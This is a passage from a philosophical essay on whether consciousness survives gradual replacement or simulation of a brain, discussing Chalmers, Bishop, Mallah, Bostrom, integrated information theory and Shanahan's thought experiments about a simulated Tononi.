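Mark Bishop used Chalmers's argument to challenge the idea that running the right computation is enough for consciousness. As Mallah explains in *The partial brain thought experiment*, Bishop supposes that Chalmers is right and Robot is conscious, then imagines replacing its chips one by one with parts that ignore their inputs and run through the same sequence of states that the chips went through during the game.

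An engineer could turn the two-part machine from the first section into such a replay. During a long press, A was on at ticks 1 and 2, and B was on at tick 2. The engineer could add clockwork that puts both parts through these states at the right times. The output would still come on at tick 3, but now it would do so even if nobody touched the input.

Bishop argues that if experience can't fade or vanish during Chalmers's replacement, it can't do so during this one either, so a system that merely replayed its states would be conscious. Consciousness then wouldn't require the ability to respond to different inputs. But without that requirement, it is hard to say why a computer performs a particular computation and a rock doesn't.

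In a reply that Mallah quotes, Chalmers says that turning a brain into a "wind-up" system would plausibly destroy its beliefs gradually. His argument relies on subjects keeping their beliefs, so it doesn't apply to this series. That reply is reasonable. In any case, the wound-up systems aren't isomorphs of the original, because functional organisation includes how a system's parts would respond to other inputs.

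Mallah finds two weaknesses in this reply. The engineers could put clockwork only in the visual areas and leave the parts responsible for beliefs alone. The beliefs would presumably survive, and they would be mistaken if visual experience did not. An opponent of Chalmers could also give the same reply about silicon, saying that the chips gradually destroy the spectator's beliefs while preserving her behaviour.

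The second point is weaker than the first. It is fairly natural to think that a system's beliefs depend on how it would respond to other situations, but much less natural to think that they depend on whether its parts are made of carbon.

### Parts of a brain

To make the first point clearer, Mallah leaves out the clockwork. He imagines removing parts of a brain and feeding the remaining parts exactly the signals that the missing parts would have sent. The remaining cells carry on as before. He argues that consciousness can't stay the same as the brain shrinks towards nothing, and that it couldn't plausibly vanish suddenly. He concludes that there must be less and less of it, and that the remaining brain can't notice.

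His example is mental arithmetic. An intact brain adds 23 and 45 and gets 68. A partial brain adds only the 2 and the 4, gets 6, and receives a signal that the second column is fine. It believes it has done a two-digit addition. It has no thoughts about the second column, not even vague or dim ones.

Mallah is a functionalist and doesn't think that silicon would end anyone's experience. But he points out that an opponent of functionalism could treat Joe in the same way. Perhaps only the remaining neurons produce experience, and it becomes more and more *partial* as they disappear. Joe would then experience less, but whatever he still experienced would be as bright or as loud as it was for the spectator.

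Phenomenal memory would then become patchy, with the gaps depending on which neurons survived. The partial brain might remember perfectly well what it was like to add the tens, but not the units. It wouldn't feel that anything was missing, because it never experienced adding the units and its record contains a complete sum.

Consciousness almost certainly ends at some point as the brain shrinks. A single neuron doesn't see a basketball game, however accurately someone feeds it signals. So Chalmers also needs an account of how experience ends in this series. But the brain's function also changes as it shrinks. A brain without visual areas can't respond if a player unexpectedly changes his shirt, unless someone outside works out what the missing areas would have done and alters the signals. Chalmers can therefore say that the subject is impaired, much as he says of blind patients who think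 they can see.

Partial consciousness also fits some orders of replacement better than others. If the surgeons work in patches, one can say that the experiences in one patch are gone while those in another remain. If they replace neurons at random, every area loses the same share, and it isn't clear which experiences would go. Mallah allows that what remains might become "fuzzy" instead, in which case the subject would be wrong about how clear her experience is. Mogensen's holism rules out the patchy version, because a part of E can't be conscious once the whole pattern has stopped counting as brain activity.

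Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, argues that two brains in the same conscious state have two experiences rather than one. Otherwise it would be harmless to copy a brain in severe pain, since the copy wouldn't add any pain. He then imagines splitting a computer that runs a conscious mind into two by slicing every wire lengthwise and inserting an insulator. A perfect insulator would turn one stream of experience into two. He argues that if the insulator blocks signals only some of the time, there can in some cases be a fractional number of experiences, such as one and a half.

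This suggests that Joe's experience is just like the spectator's, but that there is less of it, roughly as there is less pain when fewer people are in pain. Joe would be right about the red shirts. His phenomenal memories would also be just like hers, only smaller in quantity, and nobody could discover the difference by thinking back to the game.

Mogensen objects that we still need to know what happens at the end of the series. If having less experience never changes what it is like, then Robot is conscious. If the quality stays the same until the last step and then disappears, the loss is abrupt, and Bostrom doesn't dispute Chalmers's rejection of abrupt loss. Bostrom could perhaps use Mogensen's pencil example in reply, since an experience that dwindles in quantity and then stops is much like a sentence that does so. But Bostrom assumes for his examples that a computer with the right program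 would be conscious. Someone who thinks that silicon feels nothing can use his idea of quantity, but would need a different argument that chips reduce it.

### Integrated information

The accounts so far are designed to avoid a conscious subject who is badly wrong about her experience, but the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory implies that such a subject is possible. The theory identifies consciousness with integrated information (Φ), which is roughly the information that a system generates as a whole beyond what its parts generate separately. Moon and Pae (2018) explain in *Making Sense of Consciousness as Integrated Information* that theorists calculate Φ by dividing the system where the division loses the least information and measuring that loss.

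A positive Φ requires feedback. The two-part machine has none, because A affects B but B never affects A, so its Φ is zero. A different lamp could be controlled by two parts, each of which turns on if the input or the other part was on at the previous tick. The lamp is lit whenever either part is on. After one press, the parts keep each other on, so the lamp stays lit. For a run of five ticks, a row of five parts could produce the same result without feedback, if each part passed its state to the next and the lamp was lit whenever any part was on. The two lamps would look the same during that run, but only the first design has feedback.

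These two lamps aren't isomorphs in Chalmers's sense, because they have different numbers of parts. The important case is a detailed simulation of a brain. In *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence*, Shanahan (2015) reports that Tononi and his colleague Christof Koch think such a simulation on an ordinary computer would experience nothing. They consider the transistors, each of which depends on only a few others, and expect the computer to count as many tiny systems with very low Φ. Chalmers would consider the simulated neurons, which depend on one another just as the real ones did. He even extends his series to a single person making marks on paper, so he would presumably count the computer as an isomorph.

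Moon and Pae note, however, that the theory sets no limit on what a conscious system can be made of. Chips wired to one another as the neurons had been might keep the spectator's experience going, so Shanahan changes the surgery. Tiny robots in the brain send each neuron's inputs to an outside computer, which works out the response and sends it back. As the computer takes over more neurons and the connections between them, the physical feedback disappears and Φ gradually falls until it is negligible.

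The theory gives no reason to expect the patient's behaviour to change. Moon and Pae explain that integrated information concerns only the causes and effects within a system, not its inputs and outputs. Something could therefore do everything a person does without being conscious. They think this makes it mysterious what consciousness is for and how evolution could have favoured it. They recommend that the theory's supporters pay more attention to people's access to their own experience.

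Halfway through the surgery, then, the patient is less conscious than before but says nothing has changed. If her seeing and recalling belong to the same integrated system, the experience of both presumably fades together, so she has no vivid recollection against which to notice the loss.

The decline might not be smooth. According to the theory, a system isn't conscious as a whole if one of its parts has a higher Φ than the whole does. Suppose the whole brain starts with a Φ of 100 and one region would have a Φ of 40 by itself. When the whole brain's Φ drops below 40, the theory seems to imply that the patient's consciousness would shrink abruptly to whatever that region supports, leaving something like Mallah's partial consciousness.

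Shanahan objects to the theory by imagining that the patient is Tononi and that nobody tells him about the operation. The fully simulated Twin Tononi goes on defending the theory and insisting that he is conscious. Then someone shows him a scan of his head. He could refuse to believe the scan, deny that he is conscious, or give up the claim that simulations feel nothing. Refusing to believe the scan would be unreasonable. He won't deny that he is conscious, because Tononi and Koch hold that each person's own consciousness is the one thing he can be certain of, and whatever makes Tononi say this will make his twin say it too. So the twin will change his mind about simulations, and the real Tononi will have to say that the twin is wrong about being conscious.

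This shows that the position is uncomfortable but doesn't refute it, because someone who believes that the twin has no experience already expects him to say false things about it. Shanahan's argument about self-knowledge is more fundamental. If Tononi knows that he is conscious, his consciousness should have something to do with his saying so. But he hasn't measured his own Φ, and a high Φ plays no part in producing his words. Shanahan contrasts him with an imaginary machine that, unlike a brain, calculates its own Φ and reports whether it is conscious based on the result. If engineers rebuilt that machine from parts that lowered its Φ, it would get a low result and correctly report that it wasn't conscious.

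Chalmers also seems to hold that experience doesn't cause what people say about it, but he avoids the same problem if organisational invariance is true, because the organisation that produces the words "I see bright red" then also guarantees the experience. On Tononi's theory, different features of the brain produce the words and the experience, and it is largely luck that the two go together in human beings.

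Shanahan also uses memory to test how firmly anyone believes the theory. In his thought experiment, experimenters turn Tononi into his simulated twin, torture the twin, and then restore Tononi's neurons. If the theory is right, nobody felt anything during the torture. But Tononi now has a complete memory record of it and neurons with which to recall it, so he would have a vivid phenomenal memory of agony that never occurred. He could accept that it never occurred and still complain, because the recollection itself is horrible.

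So the experimenters offer him \$10,000 to go through it again, and promise to wipe the memory before they restore his neurons. If he believed the theory, he would expect no pain and no memory of pain, so he would have no reason to refuse. Shanahan suspects that nobody would accept. That is probably true, but it may show only that people aren't certain of their theories. Someone 95% confident that the twin would feel nothing would still be taking a one-in-twenty chance of being tortured.
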